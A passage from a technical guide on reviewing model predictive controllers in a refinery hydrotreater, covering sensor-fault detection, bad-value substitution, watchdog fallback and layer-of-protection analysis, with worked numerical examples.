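| Drifting | A thermometer loses 0.1 °C an hour | Comparison with other sensors or with the model | Drift that all the sensors share |
| Plausible but wrong | A quench meter reads 71% when the flow is 50% | Comparison with a second instrument | Errors that both instruments share |

In the last row, the transmitter and the DCS both take the square root of the quench meter's signal, a fault that AIChE describes as rare but hard to find. Many flow meters measure the pressure drop across a restriction, and the flow is proportional to the square root of that drop. At half the maximum flow, the drop is 25% of its maximum. Taking the square root once gives the correct 50%, but taking it again gives 71%. The reading still rises and falls with the real flow and stays within its range, but the bed has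 much less cooling than the controller's figures suggest.

Most products in Qin and Badgwell's survey could detect only complete failures, where the reading goes outside preset limits. They generally did not detect an offset or drift within those limits. The survey data are from 1999, but a current product sheet, Emerson's *DeltaV Predict and DeltaV PredictPro* (2024), covers bad, uncertain and frozen inputs and does not mention drift. A team should assume that its controller cannot detect a drifting thermometer unless the vendor demonstrates otherwise.

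### How a status flag gets lost

Checking the status flag is the simplest of these tests, but the flag has to pass from the instrument through the DCS to the controller, and a setting at any point can remove it. For example, Yokogawa's manual for its EJX930A transmitter lists three options for what the device sends after it diagnoses certain faults. Two mark the reading as bad, but the third, "Off", sends the measured value marked as good.

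A meter can also hide a fault by changing the value it sends. *Programming Error Handling*, part of a 2008 manual for the MMS-3 meter, describes options for ignoring an error, going to the high or low limit, holding the last value, or sending a fixed error value. If a technician chose "hold last value" years ago, the predictive controller may receive a steady, plausible value from a meter that has stopped measuring.

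Default settings deserve a check too. Rockwell Automation's *Modular Multivariable Control (MMC)* describes a small controller that takes a fault flag with each measurement, with a default value meaning "good health". If an engineer forgot to connect the flag, the controller would treat a failed sensor as working. Cuadrado Alvarado's thesis, *Puesta en marcha de herramienta de control DMC en una planta*, reproduces AspenTech's list of settings for DMCplus, which has a comparable default. The code for which way an MV can still move starts at zero, meaning either way. AspenTech advises engineers who cannot supply this information to warn the plant's operators that the protection is missing.

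The best check is to disconnect the sensor at the instrument and watch what arrives at the controller. Forcing a bad status on a DCS screen tests only the last part of the path. Testing one sensor behind each of the 24 readings at Mina Abdullah would take four hours at ten minutes each, which seems little time to spend during a shutdown.

### Good readings that look bad

Rejecting a reading that reflects a real problem can be more dangerous than accepting a bad one. *A complex DCS quandary* (Control, 2024) describes a fired heater starting up on refinery fuel gas whose heating value varied widely. The measured temperature rose above the top of its scale. The DCS loop treated the reading as bad, switched itself to manual and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed during the busy start-up, and the loop nearly burnt the heater.

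The loop was following a sensible rule that it should not suddenly cut the fuel when a thermocouple (a temperature sensor made of two joined wires) fails and its signal goes to the top of the scale. But such a reading can also mean that the heater is extremely hot. Control adds that some newer transmitters mark a reading as "uncertain" as soon as it passes the configured scale, even when the sensor can still measure accurately. The loop then drops to manual unless an engineer has ticked an option called "use uncertain as good". So swapping a 1999 transmitter for a 2024 model, which most people would call a like-for-like replacement, can change how a loop behaves in an emergency.

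A bad reading may also clear alarms. According to Rockwell Automation's *Processing Faults*, when one of the company's single-loop controllers receives a bad reading, it switches to manual and clears the high, low, rate-of-change and deviation alarms calculated from it. An operator who sees a high-temperature alarm clear could easily think the temperature has come down. The team should make sure that a separate bad-reading alarm replaces the cleared ones.

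The bed in the earlier limit table trips at 395 °C, so the validity range for its temperature reading has to extend well above that. If an engineer sets the upper end at 390 °C, a true reading of 392 °C counts as a fault, and the controller may keep using a last good value of 389 °C while the bed heats towards the trip.

A rate-of-change test has the same weakness. A limit of 20 °C a minute would catch a broken thermocouple whose output jumps 200 °C between two readings, which is faster than a catalyst bed can change, but the process engineer has to confirm that no real excursion could exceed the limit. If the software compares each reading with the previous raw one, it can also accept a value it has just rejected. When a reading falls suddenly from 370 °C to 340 °C and stays there, the test rejects the first 340 °C reading but accepts the next one a minute later because the two are the same.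 Comparing each reading with the last accepted one avoids this problem.

### Finding drift

A second sensor helps, but when the two disagree, their readings alone do not show which one is wrong. An old Fisher manual describes a controller that averages two sensors and uses the average from the previous sample as its reference. When the deviation exceeds a limit, the controller drops the outlying sensor and uses the other. It readmits the dropped sensor if the value returns to within the limit.

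Discarding whichever of two sensors is farther from their previous average should work for a sudden fault. If both sensors read 370 °C and one jumps to 380 °C, their distances from the previous average are 10 °C and zero. The test is poor for drift, because the average moves too. If one sensor creeps up to 380 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, the previous average is 374.95 °C and the distances are 5.05 °C and 4.95 °C, so ordinary noise could make the controller discard the sound sensor. With three sensors, the DCS can use the middle reading, which one faulty sensor cannot shift far.

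The process model's predictions can be used to check a sensor when there is no second sensor to compare it with. In the AspenTech settings that Cuadrado Alvarado reproduces, the controller keeps a running total of its prediction errors for each CV. A drifting thermometer would make that total rise or fall steadily, but so would ageing catalyst, which makes the bed cooler than the model predicts. One way to tell the two causes apart is to check neighbouring thermometers, since a change in the catalyst or feed should affect several readings, while a faulty sensor should affect only its own.

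Thermometer drift is hard to see under automatic control because the controller keeps bringing the reading back to target. If a bed thermometer slowly comes to read 6 °C low, the controller raises the inlet temperature by 4 °C, at the earlier gain of 1.5. The bed is then 6 °C too hot, but its recorded temperature is still on target. The only clue on the screen is an inlet temperature 4 °C higher than usual for that feed.

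Kettunen and Jämsä-Jounela built a method that detects such faults and corrects them. A statistical model, fitted to past plant data, estimates what each sensor should read. If the error between estimate and reading stays above a threshold, the software gradually replaces the reading:

$$L=\frac{c-c_{\min}}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}},\qquad v=v_f-L\,(v_f-v_{\text{est}})$$

Here $v_f$ is the suspect reading, $v_{\text{est}}$ is the estimate, $v$ is the value the controller receives, and $c$ is a counter that rises by one in every cycle with a fault. Correction begins when the counter passes $c_{\min}$ and is complete at $c_{\max}$. Suppose a thermometer reads 360 °C, the estimate is 370 °C, $c_{\min}$ is 10, $c_{\max}$ is 30, and $c$ is 20. Then $L$ is 0.5 and the controller receives 365 °C.

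Kettunen and Jämsä-Jounela tested the method on a simulated refinery unit that removes aromatic compounds, where it detected and countered the most common faults in analysers, flow meters and thermometers. In a reactor, though, a real temperature excursion also departs from past data. If a bed rises to 385 °C when the statistical model predicts 372 °C, the method might slowly replace a true reading with a false one. They warn that finding a fault in the wrong variable could be catastrophic in a safety-critical process. A cautious compromise would be to let such software raise a suspiciously low bed temperature reading but never lower a high one without an engineer's agreement.

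### Why a frozen reading keeps the controller pushing

A frozen thermometer makes the controller's forecasts wrong because the controller adds the difference between the reading and the model's prediction to every later forecast. Suppose a bed is at 370 °C, the target is 373 °C, and the thermometer has frozen at 370 °C but still reports good status. Each 1 °C increase at the inlet raises the bed temperature by 1.5 °C, both in the plant and in the model. For simplicity, assume the bed settles after each move.

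| Moves made | Total rise at inlet | Actual bed | Reading | Model alone | Bias | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 °C | 370 °C | 370 °C | 370 °C | 0 °C | 370 °C |
| 1 | 2 °C | 373 °C | 370 °C | 373 °C | −3 °C | 370 °C |
| 2 | 4 °C | 376 °C | 370 °C | 376 °C | −6 °C | 370 °C |
| 3 | 6 °C | 379 °C | 370 °C | 379 °C | −9 °C | 370 °C |

The first move was correct, and a controller using the model alone would have stopped there. But the correction attributes the missing 3 °C to a disturbance cooling the bed, so the controller adds another 2 °C, and then another. It stops at the clamp, 6 °C above the starting point. Without a clamp or some other limit, it would continue until an alarm or the trip stopped it.

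The team can use this to judge the freeze test. At the earlier speed limit of 0.5 °C a minute, the inlet takes 12 minutes to rise by 6 °C. If the test needs 30 identical readings, taken one a minute, it would find the fault 18 minutes after the controller had reached the clamp. Requiring only five would limit the rise to about 2.5 °C at the inlet and 3.75 °C in the bed. The shorter test works only if the readings have enough decimal places, because a steady bed temperature can repeat for an hour without any fault if the DCS rounds it to whole degrees.

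### What the controller uses instead

The simplest response to a rejected reading is **holding the last good value**. This avoids a sudden jump and suits a gap of a minute or two, but a held value has the same effect as a frozen reading. If the controller keeps calculating the bias from it, the sequence in the table will follow even though the system detected the fault.

Held values can also mislead operators. In *DC block feedback status handling*, a post on Emerson's user forum, a plant engineer describes pumps whose drives stop when they lose communication with the DCS. The DCS marks the signal as bad but holds the last good value, so its screen shows a stopped pump as running. A predictive controller that used this signal to determine whether cooling was available would act as if the stopped pump were still running.

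**Using the model's prediction** avoids the runaway correction. In Qin and Badgwell's survey, both Honeywell's and AspenTech's controllers replaced a failed reading with the predicted value unless engineers had marked the variable as critical. In the frozen-bed example, the prediction after one move is 373 °C, and the controller stops making corrections. But it now has no feedback for that variable, so if a new feed heats the bed by 5 °C, it will not detect the change.

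The time limit on this substitution therefore matters. Emerson's product uses timers to stop simulated values from continuing for long periods. In a discussion on the company's forum, *"Disable" constraint variable in MPC-Pro*, Lou Heavner explained that one option keeps simulating the variable for one "time to steady state", the time the process takes to settle after a change. James Beall added that a setting can lengthen or shorten this period, but that it had not worked as documented in one software version, probably 13.3.

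For a hazardous variable, the limit on how long the controller runs without feedback should depend on how quickly the variable could reach its alarm, not on the settling time. Suppose a bed is 10 °C below its alarm and an unmeasured change could heat it by 0.5 °C a minute. The controller can safely run without feedback for at most 20 minutes, even if the unit takes 90 minutes to settle. The operator needs part of that time to respond, so 10 minutes might be a better setting. Because of Beall's warning, someone should also check the limit with a stopwatch.

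**Removing the variable** from the calculation stops the controller from acting on a value it can no longer measure, but it also removes the variable's limit. In the earlier conflict between sulphur and bed temperature, removing the bed's CV would let the controller meet the sulphur limit in full, and the bed would reach its alarm at 383 °C. At the time of the survey, Honeywell's controller combined two of these responses, using the prediction first and dropping the variable from its objective if the fault lasted longer than a set time.

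John's controller ran a fired heater with limits on stack emissions. The sampling system stopped for about five minutes at a time to calibrate or clean itself and held the last reading until it resumed, which caused problems if emissions were high when the pause began. John preferred to remove the variable during these pauses because the site's models for carbon monoxide were "a little dicey". Removal seems reasonable for an emission limit and a five-minute gap, but it would be a bad choice for the only temperature reading in a catalyst bed.

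### Critical variables

Engineers mark a reading as critical if the controller should stop without it. Qin and Badgwell report that Honeywell's and AspenTech's controllers turned off immediately if a critical controlled variable failed. The *CRITICAL* page in the manual for APMonitor, a modelling and control program, describes the same arrangement, in which a bad critical measurement turns the application off and returns control to the operator. The setting is off by default, so no measurement is treated as critical until somebody marks it.

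Vendors have a reason to keep the list short. Emerson presents its handling of bad inputs as a way to achieve the highest possible service factor, which is the share of time that the controller is running. DeltaV PredictPro has an option to keep running after losing an input, but Emerson's smaller product, DeltaV Predict, does not. A company that moves from Predict to PredictPro may gain a good deal of running time, but it may also start relying on substitution rules that nobody has reviewed.

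Marking every input as critical would not be safe either. Suppose each of 24 inputs goes bad briefly once every 200 days. If all 24 are critical, the controller stops about every eight days, compared with about every 67 days if only three are. Each stop leaves the operators with a unit that may be running close to several limits. Frequent stops also tempt engineers to clear the critical marks one by one until the list no longer protects anything.

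No public rule determines which variables should be on the list of critical ones. A workable test, inferred from how the substitutes fail, is to ask what would happen if the controller ran for its full time limit on the predicted value while the real value moved the wrong way. If the bed could reach its alarm in that time and no other CV would restrain the controller, the variable should be on the list. A sulphur analyser would usually stay off it, because a few hours of slightly wrong diesel is a commercial problem. The answer can depend on the state of the plant, since a bed temperature that is dispensable while four good thermometers remain may become critical when only one is left.

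### The thermocouples at Mina Abdullah

The Mina Abdullah specification records that the refinery wanted faulty thermocouples excluded from the bed averages, but the design used each one's last good value instead.

Current products offer support for the refinery's view. Watlow's *Criteria for a Valid Value*, which the company updated in August 2026, excludes inputs with bad status from calculations. But the better rule depends on what the calculation is for. Consider an illustrative bed with ten thermocouples and a limit of 405 °C on its highest reading. Nine read 370 °C and one, in a hot spot, reads 400 °C. The average is

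$$\frac{9\times 370+400}{10}=373\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

In this example, the trimmed average, which leaves out the highest and lowest readings, is 370 °C, and the maximum is 400 °C. The hot sensor then fails, and after that the whole bed warms by 10 °C.

| Hot sensor | Average | Trimmed average | Maximum | Average after warming | Maximum after warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 373 °C | 370 °C | 400 °C | 383 °C | 410 °C |
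| Dropped | 370 °C | 370 °C | 370 °C | 380 °C | 380 °C |
| Held at 400 °C | 373 °C | 370 °C | 400 °C | 382 °C | 400 °C |
| Held at 370 °C, from before the hot spot formed | 370 °C | 370 °C | 370 °C | 379 °C | 380 °C |

When one sensor out of ten fails, holding its last value or dropping it makes little difference to the average. Holding is better at the moment of failure if the held value is recent, because dropping the sensor lowers the average by 3 °C although the bed has not cooled. A controller with a target of 373 °C would respond by raising the inlet temperature by 2 °C, and the hot spot would then reach about 403 °C.

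The refinery's rule of dropping failed sensors from the average has a greater advantage over holding their last values as more sensors fail. If four of the ten sensors are held at 370 °C and the bed warms by 10 °C, the average rises by only 6 °C. With those four dropped, it rises by the full 10 °C. Thermocouples inside a reactor are hard to replace while it is running, so a held value could stay in the average for months.

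A third rule would combine the advantages of the other two. The DCS could replace the failed sensor's reading with the average of the others plus the sensor's last known difference from that average, here 30 °C. The bed average would stay at 373 °C when the sensor failed and rise correctly to 383 °C when the bed warmed. It would still miss any later growth of the hot spot. Whichever rule the company chooses, the DCS should mark the average as bad when too few sensors remain. AVEVA, a supplier of industrial software, has a status code for a value derived from several sources when fewer of them are good than the value requires.

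The maximum is the more serious problem, and the specification has no bad-value rule for it. After the bed warms, the true maximum is 410 °C, which is 5 °C over the limit, but none of the three rows with a failed sensor shows this. When the sensor drops out, the apparent margin grows from 5 °C to 35 °C, which could lead the controller to heat the bed. Holding an old value has the same effect. Holding a recent value keeps the apparent margin small but does not show that the hot spot is getting worse.

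An average can stay roughly right when a sensor fails, but a maximum may depend entirely on the failed sensor, so the team should write a separate rule for the maximum. If the failed sensor was recently the hottest, the DCS could mark the maximum as bad and treat it as critical. If it was one of the cooler ones, the controller could continue with a reduced temperature limit until an engineer has looked at the bed. A trimmed average cannot replace this check because it leaves out the hot spot even when every sensor works.

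### Analysers, laboratory results and inferentials

Product quality measurements may also be old, even when they are valid. Howes and colleagues describe a reactor whose gas analyser gave a result every 10 to 20 minutes. If a predictive controller runs once a minute, up to 19 cycles out of 20 have no new result. A controller that treated the repeated value as new would behave as if the analyser had frozen between samples. Qin and Badgwell describe the usual solution, in which the controller skips the bias update until a new result arrives, and a counter disables control of that CV if too many cycles pass without one.

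The counter works only if the controller can distinguish a new result from a repeated one. Two consecutive samples may give the same number, so a change in value is not a reliable sign of a new result. A signal from the analyser that it has finished a sample is more reliable. Heavner mentions a ready-made function in Emerson's system that holds the last value, marks it as constant until a new one arrives, and can detect a calibration.

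Companies often fill the gaps with an inferential. Howes and colleagues, for example, combined their slow analyser with a mass-balance model and report a tenfold reduction in composition swings. The estimate still needs correcting against real measurements, often from the laboratory, and the correction can go wrong in two simple ways.

One problem is the delay between taking a sample and getting its result. Suppose a sample taken at 06:00 contains 12 ppm of sulphur, and the result arrives at 10:00. The inferential estimate was 11 ppm at 06:00 and is 8 ppm at 10:00. The correction should be 12 − 11 = 1 ppm, which makes the present estimate 9 ppm. If the software compares the result with the 10:00 estimate instead, it adds 4 ppm, and the controller heats the reactor to reduce an excess that no longer exists. The DCS therefore has to store the estimate from the time of sampling, and whoever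 takes the sample has to record that time accurately.

The other is a wrong entry, such as a technician typing 90 ppm for a result of 9.0 ppm. The inferential then jumps by 81 ppm, and the controller raises the inlet temperature until it meets a limit, perhaps 6 °C higher. Correcting the estimate with only part of each new result reduces the error. APMonitor's *FSTATUS* describes a setting of this kind, between 0 and 1, for how much of a measurement the model uses. At 0.3 the jump would still be about 24 ppm, far more than enough to make the controller raise the inlet temperature to its limit. Implausible results therefore still need to be rejected until the laboratory confirms them, for instance any that would change the estimate by more than 5 ppm.

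Inferentials also fail when the plant operates outside the conditions in the data that engineers used to fit them. Suppose the data for a sulphur estimate came from feeds with 10 to 20% coker gas oil. At 40%, the formula will still produce a number, with a good status and no warning. The team can ask for the lowest and highest value of each input in the original data and have the DCS mark the estimate as uncertain when any input falls outside its range. This test is only partial because low flow and high temperature, for example, may each appear in the data but never together.

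The process model has the same limitation. Howes and colleagues describe an air separation unit where engineers had fitted the model to steps of 2 to 3%, but the working controller made moves of 30 to 40%. They say such differences can cause errors of as much as 100 to 200% in important gains. In this case, the controller made the plant oscillate.

Neural networks, an early form of learned model in these products, can fail more abruptly. Qin and Badgwell explain that the calculated gain in a common type of network falls to zero outside the training data. The effect on the controller depends on its tuning. If a bed is 3 °C too cold and the true gain is 1.5 but the calculated gain is only 0.1, a controller with no penalty on moves computes an inlet temperature increase of 3/0.1 = 30 °C. With the earlier penalty of 2.25, it computes an increase of about 0.13 °C, which leaves the bed too cold.

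Two of the surveyed products had defences against this. Aspen Target calculated a confidence index as it ran, and when the index was poor, it gradually switched off the neural part and relied on a linear model. Process Perfecter, from Pavilion Technologies, put upper and lower bounds on the gains. Either defence is easy to test in simulation by moving one input steadily beyond the fitted range and watching the gain and the size of the controller's next move.

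## Checking fallback and independence from safety systems

A predictive controller stops working when its computer crashes, its network connection drops, a calculation fails to finish, an operator switches it off or a critical sensor fails. The unit then depends on its DCS loops, often while it is running close to several limits. The review team needs to know how those loops will respond in the first few minutes, and whether the safety trip would still work if they responded incorrectly.

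### Noticing that the controller has stopped

MPC software normally runs on dedicated servers connected to the DCS, as McBul of Rockwell Automation describes. Sharpe and Rezabek, in Hydrocarbon Processing (2004), say this arrangement usually requires some custom DCS programming for the operators' on/off switch, the fail-safe logic and a watchdog timer.

The predictive controller has to keep resetting the watchdog timer. At the end of each cycle, it sends the DCS a number that differs from the last one, a signal ABB calls a "heartbeat". If the number stops changing for longer than the timer allows, the DCS takes back control of its loops and sounds an alarm.

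The most important thing to check is which program sends the heartbeat number. If a separate communications program sends it, the heartbeat can continue for hours after the calculation has hung, so the number should change only when a full cycle has finished. A one-way heartbeat also misses some faults, such as when the server stops receiving readings but can still send setpoints. To catch this, the DCS can return each number to the server, which stops sending setpoints if the reply is missing.

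The timer has to be long enough that one lost message does not stop the controller, but short enough that the operator can respond before the process reaches a limit. A controller that runs once a minute might have a three-minute timer. If the operator needs another five minutes to respond after the alarm, a bed heating by 0.5 °C a minute warms by 4 °C over the eight minutes, which is too much for a unit running 2 °C below its limit.

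The tests in this table come from reasoning about how the parts work, not from a published standard. Engineers can try them on a simulator first, then on the real connection while the unit is shut down or running steadily.

| What fails | Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The server | Cut its power | Every loop returns to DCS control within the timer's limit, and an alarm sounds |
| The network | Unplug the cable, then reconnect it | The same, and the controller does not restart until an operator allows it |
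| Readings only | Block messages from the DCS to the server | The server stops sending setpoints |
| The calculation | Give it too little time to finish | The heartbeat stops, and no partial result reaches a loop |
| Nothing; the operator switches off | Press the switch with the server disconnected | The loops return to DCS control at once |

The last test shows whether the switch is in the DCS itself. A switch that only sends a request to the server does not work when the server has crashed.

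A calculation that finishes late can be as harmful as one that never finishes, because its moves are based on the plant's state a minute or more earlier. Control can continue after one missed cycle, since the controller could send the next move from the previous cycle's plan. But it would be acting without feedback, so the team should ask how many missed cycles the software tolerates.

Sharpe and Rezabek say that a predictive controller built into the DCS needs no watchdog and no custom logic for failures. Sharpe worked for Emerson, which sells such controllers. The design removes the separate server and its connection, but a calculation can still fail to finish and operators can switch the controller off, so both cases still need to be tested.

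### Where the loops stop

When the predictive controller stops, each DCS loop that it was sending setpoints to normally continues in automatic at the last setpoint it received. A valve that the controller was moving directly normally stays where it was, and nothing controls it until an operator or another loop takes over. The team should therefore mark every MV that the controller moves directly.

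Holding the last value when a controller fails is a common rule. *UFC 3-430-11*, a set of American facilities criteria, requires a failed controller with no backup to switch to manual, hold its last output and send an alarm. The rule suits a steady process, but it did not suit the fired heater, which kept receiving too much fuel, or the batch reactor, whose cooling water stayed low.

A predictive controller makes this problem worse because it often moves a setpoint past its final value for a while to get a faster response. Suppose a bed is at 376 °C and its target is 379 °C. At a gain of 1.5, the inlet has to rise by 2 °C. The controller raises it by 4 °C and plans to lower it by 2 °C ten minutes later, which is reasonable as long as both moves happen. If the server crashes between them, the inlet stays 4 °C higher and the bed settles at 382 °C, 2 °C above its limit.

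The team should therefore decide, for each MV, whether to hold the last value or move to a safer one. On the hydrotreater, the DCS could lower the inlet setpoint by 2 °C over four minutes whenever the controller stops unexpectedly. In the example, that would bring the bed back to 379 °C, but some diesel would contain too much sulphur. The ramp also needs its own review, since a setpoint that moves by itself could confuse an operator who has just taken over.

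A fired heater is a good example of this kind of fallback. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes control systems that cut a heater's fuel to a minimum when the flow through its tubes drops. The small flame doesn't damage the tubes, and because it stays lit, operators don't have to purge and relight the heater. Running at minimum fuel is safer than holding the last setpoint and much cheaper than a shutdown.

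When a measurement fails and the time limit on its simulated value runs out, what the controller does next may depend on a menu setting. Many recent designs let the user choose the fail mode, according to Control Global's *Advances in model predictive control*. The team should check that setting on the actual controller, because the specification may predate the setting.

### Changing over without a jump

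Engineers call a changeover bumpless if it doesn't make a setpoint or valve jump. *UFC 3-430-11* requires this in both directions between automatic and manual. In a simple DCS loop, the valve position $u$ is the sum of a term proportional to the error $e$ and a stored term $I$ that builds up over time:

$$u=K_c\,e+I$$

To avoid a jump, the DCS calculates the stored term from the valve's present position $u_0$ at the moment of changeover:

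$$I=u_0-K_c\,e$$

Suppose a fuel valve is 40% open, the temperature is 2 °C below its setpoint and $K_c$ is 3% per degree. The stored term should be 40 − 6 = 34%. If the loop kept an old value of 50%, the valve would jump to 56% as soon as the operator switched to automatic.

While the predictive controller is off, its stored value for each manipulated variable has to follow the real setpoint, so that its first move after it is switched on starts from that setpoint. When the controller stops, the loop should keep the setpoint that the DCS accepted. If the controller sent 352 °C and a clamp limited it to 350 °C, the loop must stay at 350 °C.

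Engineers can test this by recording every setpoint and valve position just before and just after each changeover, in both directions. The test should include an awkward case, such as one where an operator has manually moved the inlet setpoint 1 °C above the controller's upper limit. The controller will move the setpoint back within the limit, and the engineers should confirm that it does so at the permitted speed instead of in one step. The fallback can still be poor even if the changeover causes no jump, as the bed that settled at 382 °C shows.

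### The controller in a risk analysis

After a HAZOP, companies often use a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how likely the worst accidents are. The team multiplies the frequency of the event that starts the accident by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. A predictive controller can start an accident, so it belongs at the beginning of this calculation.

HSE does not allow a company to claim a rate below $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures an hour for an ordinary control system. This is 0.088 failures a year, or one in about 11 years. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, sets the same limit. Kenexis reports that most companies round the yearly figure to 0.1.

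Marszal, who has worked on the standard since 1994 as a member of the ISA 84 committee, concedes that the figure is pessimistic. At that rate, a plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, more than most engineers see in practice. But the figure also has to cover human errors, such as leaving a loop in manual. A company that claims a better rate is in effect claiming that its controller meets safety integrity level 1, the lowest grade of safety system, and must design, test and maintain it accordingly.

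For a predictive controller, the bound should be only a starting point for the failure rate. HSE wants any failure rate to be supported by operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data. A plant's first predictive controller has no such record, and a wrong price or a reversed gain can make it cause harm even when no equipment fails. If logs from similar units showed two dangerous episodes in five years, the team should use a rate of 0.4 a year. HSE also classes any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and asks for an adequate assessment of its risks, though its page dates from when parts of the related standard IEC 61508 were still drafts.

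The rules on credit for protection are stricter. Under IEC 61511, the team can credit a safeguard in the basic control system with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. The team can count only one such safeguard if the control system itself started the event, or two if something else did. An alarm that reaches the operator through the DCS counts toward this limit.

Some companies are stricter and give the control system no credit when it is the cause. Burns & McDonnell's *Improve Operations and Reduce Process Risk by Automating the Application of Knowledge* calls this policy Approach A. HSE goes further and says that a risk evaluation should treat failure of the control system as part of how the hazard starts, and should not count the control system as a way of reducing risk.

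Here is how the choice affects an illustrative runaway in the hydrotreater, if the predictive controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, the operator misses one alarm in ten and the separate trip fails once in 100 demands:

| Safeguards credited | Calculation | Runaway once in |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | 0.1 × 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| Trip and alarm | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 10,000 years |
| Trip, alarm and the controller's own bed limit | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 100,000 years |

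The last row is wrong because the controller that failed also enforces the limit. Teaching slides from Purdue University give the same rule for single loops, that a team should not count the failed loop's equipment as protection. The second row is acceptable under IEC 61511 if the alarm uses a different thermometer and input card from the controller. Approach A allows only the first row.

Treating the predictive controller and the DCS as one control system is simpler and safer, unless somebody has analysed the parts they share in detail. The two usually share thermometers, input cards and a network, and a drifting thermometer could give both a wrong reading. A project team might argue that the predictive controller runs on its own server, so its failure leaves the DCS intact and the DCS should earn credit for two safeguards. This argument has some merit, since a wrong price on the server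 does not affect the DCS, but it does not cover faults in the shared parts.

Adding a second server doesn't change the calculation either. According to Marszal, a standby controller does not count as independent of the main one under the standard, because it takes over only if the system detects that the main one has failed. A standby predictive controller also runs the same model, so it has the same wrong gain.

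The team can also make the opposite mistake and count one failure many times. If the worksheet lists "wrong setpoint from the predictive controller" under each of ten loops, at 0.1 a year each, the total is one failure a year instead of 0.1. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024) warns that adding up many control-system causes can give an unrealistic total and make a trip appear to be in high-demand mode. HSE defines that mode as more than one demand a year. One more cause at 0.1 would push the total over that threshold, and the company might have to redesign an adequate trip.

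### The dispute over compressor vibration

At Mina Abdullah, the refinery and the controller's vendor disagreed about where to put a safeguard against compressor vibration. The refinery asked for an additional DCS override, which would take over a setpoint or valve when vibration passed a limit. The vendor proposed leaving the override in the predictive controller.

Whatever the vendor's motives, its position makes engineering sense. A predictive controller can weigh vibration against the unit's other variables and start to act before vibration reaches its limit. An override in the DCS may also work against the controller, with one raising the compressor's load while the other lowers it.

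The refinery's position looks stronger on safety. An override in the DCS still works when the predictive controller is off, and it doesn't depend on a linear model of vibration, which may change abruptly with speed or flow. It is also much faster. If vibration is 15 micrometres below the trip level and rising by 0.5 micrometres a second, the compressor will trip in 30 seconds. That could fall entirely between two cycles of a controller that runs once a minute, while a DCS loop that runs once a second would have about 30 chances to respond.

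The two can work together. The predictive controller can keep vibration below an inner limit, with a DCS override at a higher one and the compressor's own trip beyond that. A reviewer should ask:

- What limits vibration when the predictive controller is off?
- How fast can vibration rise, and how often does each function check it?
- Do the controller, the override and the trip use the same probe?
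- Does the predictive controller know when the override is active, so that it stops pushing against it?
- What else happens when the override reduces the compressor's load?

The last question matters most if the compressor circulates hydrogen through the reactor. Slowing the compressor protects it but reduces cooling of the catalyst. In the earlier illustration, the lowest flow of recycled hydrogen raised the bed outlet temperature by 3 °C. An override that protects one piece of equipment but endangers another belongs in the HAZOP worksheet as both a safeguard and a cause.

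In the LOPA, an override in the predictive controller gets no credit for protecting against that controller's own failures. An override in the DCS could be credited with up to a tenfold risk reduction if its probe and input card are separate, but it would then be counted in place of the DCS alarm.

### Does running closer to limits cause more trips?

Every trip is a demand on the safety system. A predictive controller could cause more trips by keeping the unit closer to its limits, or fewer by steadying the process.

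A higher average temperature need not bring ordinary variation closer to the trip. Suppose the hydrotreater's bed averages 374 °C under manual control and varies by 6 °C either way, but averages 378 °C with the predictive controller and varies by only 2 °C either way. Its highest normal temperature is 380 °C in both cases, 15 °C below the trip.

Upsets such as a lost quench valve or a sudden change of feed are different, because they add to whatever temperature the bed already has. An upset now has to add only 17 °C to reach the trip, compared with 21 °C before. Suppose there are ten upsets a year, and the chance that one adds more than $d$ degrees is

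$$P(d)=e^{-d/5}$$

Demands on the trip rise from $10\,e^{-21/5}\approx 0.15$ a year to $10\,e^{-17/5}\approx 0.33$, slightly more than double. To keep demands at the original rate, the controller would have to prevent about 55% of the upsets, or shrink them enough to reduce demands by the same amount.

A controller may prevent trips from some causes. For example, if it measures a change in feed, it can cut the inlet temperature before the bed warms. But it can do little about a broken quench valve, and it adds upsets when it fails. The effect on trips therefore probably differs between units, and a team should be suspicious of a project that claims fewer trips only because the temperature chart looks smoother.

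A refinery could try to answer this question from its own records, but trips are too rare to help much. At these rates, the expected difference over five years is less than one trip. Alarms are a better measure because they are more frequent. With the alarm set at 383 °C, the same formula gives about 1.7 alarms a year before the project and 3.7 after it. The refinery should therefore count alarms and upsets for a year or two before it switches the controller on, and keep the alarm setting unchanged in the meantime.

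### Predictive control designed around a safe region

Researchers have tried to design controllers that reduce demands on the safety systems. In *Operational Safety of Chemical Processes via Safe Model Predictive Control*, Albalawi, Durand and Christofides argue that single-loop controllers cause unnecessary alarms and shutdowns because they can't account for interactions between variables. They propose replacing the traditional control layer with a predictive controller that has safety-based constraints. Alarms, trips and relief valves would continue to act independently.

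Their method uses a Lyapunov function, $V$, a single number that measures how far the process is from its normal operating point. Within a known region around that point, a simple backup control law can always make $V$ smaller. A separate safety logic unit chooses a maximum value, $\rho_{sp}$, that defines the safe region, using data such as the likelihood that equipment will fail. If the process is outside the safe region, the controller has to obey a limit that tightens with time:

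$$V(\tilde x(t))\le\tilde\rho(t),\qquad \frac{d\tilde\rho}{dt}=K_c(t)\left(\rho_{sp}-\tilde\rho(t)\right)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the predicted condition of the process, $\tilde\rho$ is the moving limit and $K_c$ is how quickly that limit tightens (not the loop gain with the same symbol). The controller sets $K_c$ along with its moves, and a penalty applies for as long as $\tilde\rho$ stays above $\rho_{sp}$. Another constraint makes $V$ fall at least as fast as it would under the backup law.

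For example, suppose a reactor is 10 °C too hot. Let $V$ be the square of its temperature error, so $V$ starts at 100, and let the safety logic set $\rho_{sp}$ to 20, which corresponds to an error of about 4.5 °C. If $K_c$ is 0.1 per minute, the limit on $V$ after ten minutes is $20+80\,e^{-1}\approx 49$, so the reactor can be at most about 7 °C too hot by then. An ordinary predictive controller might cool it as fast, but only if engineers happened to choose suitable weights.

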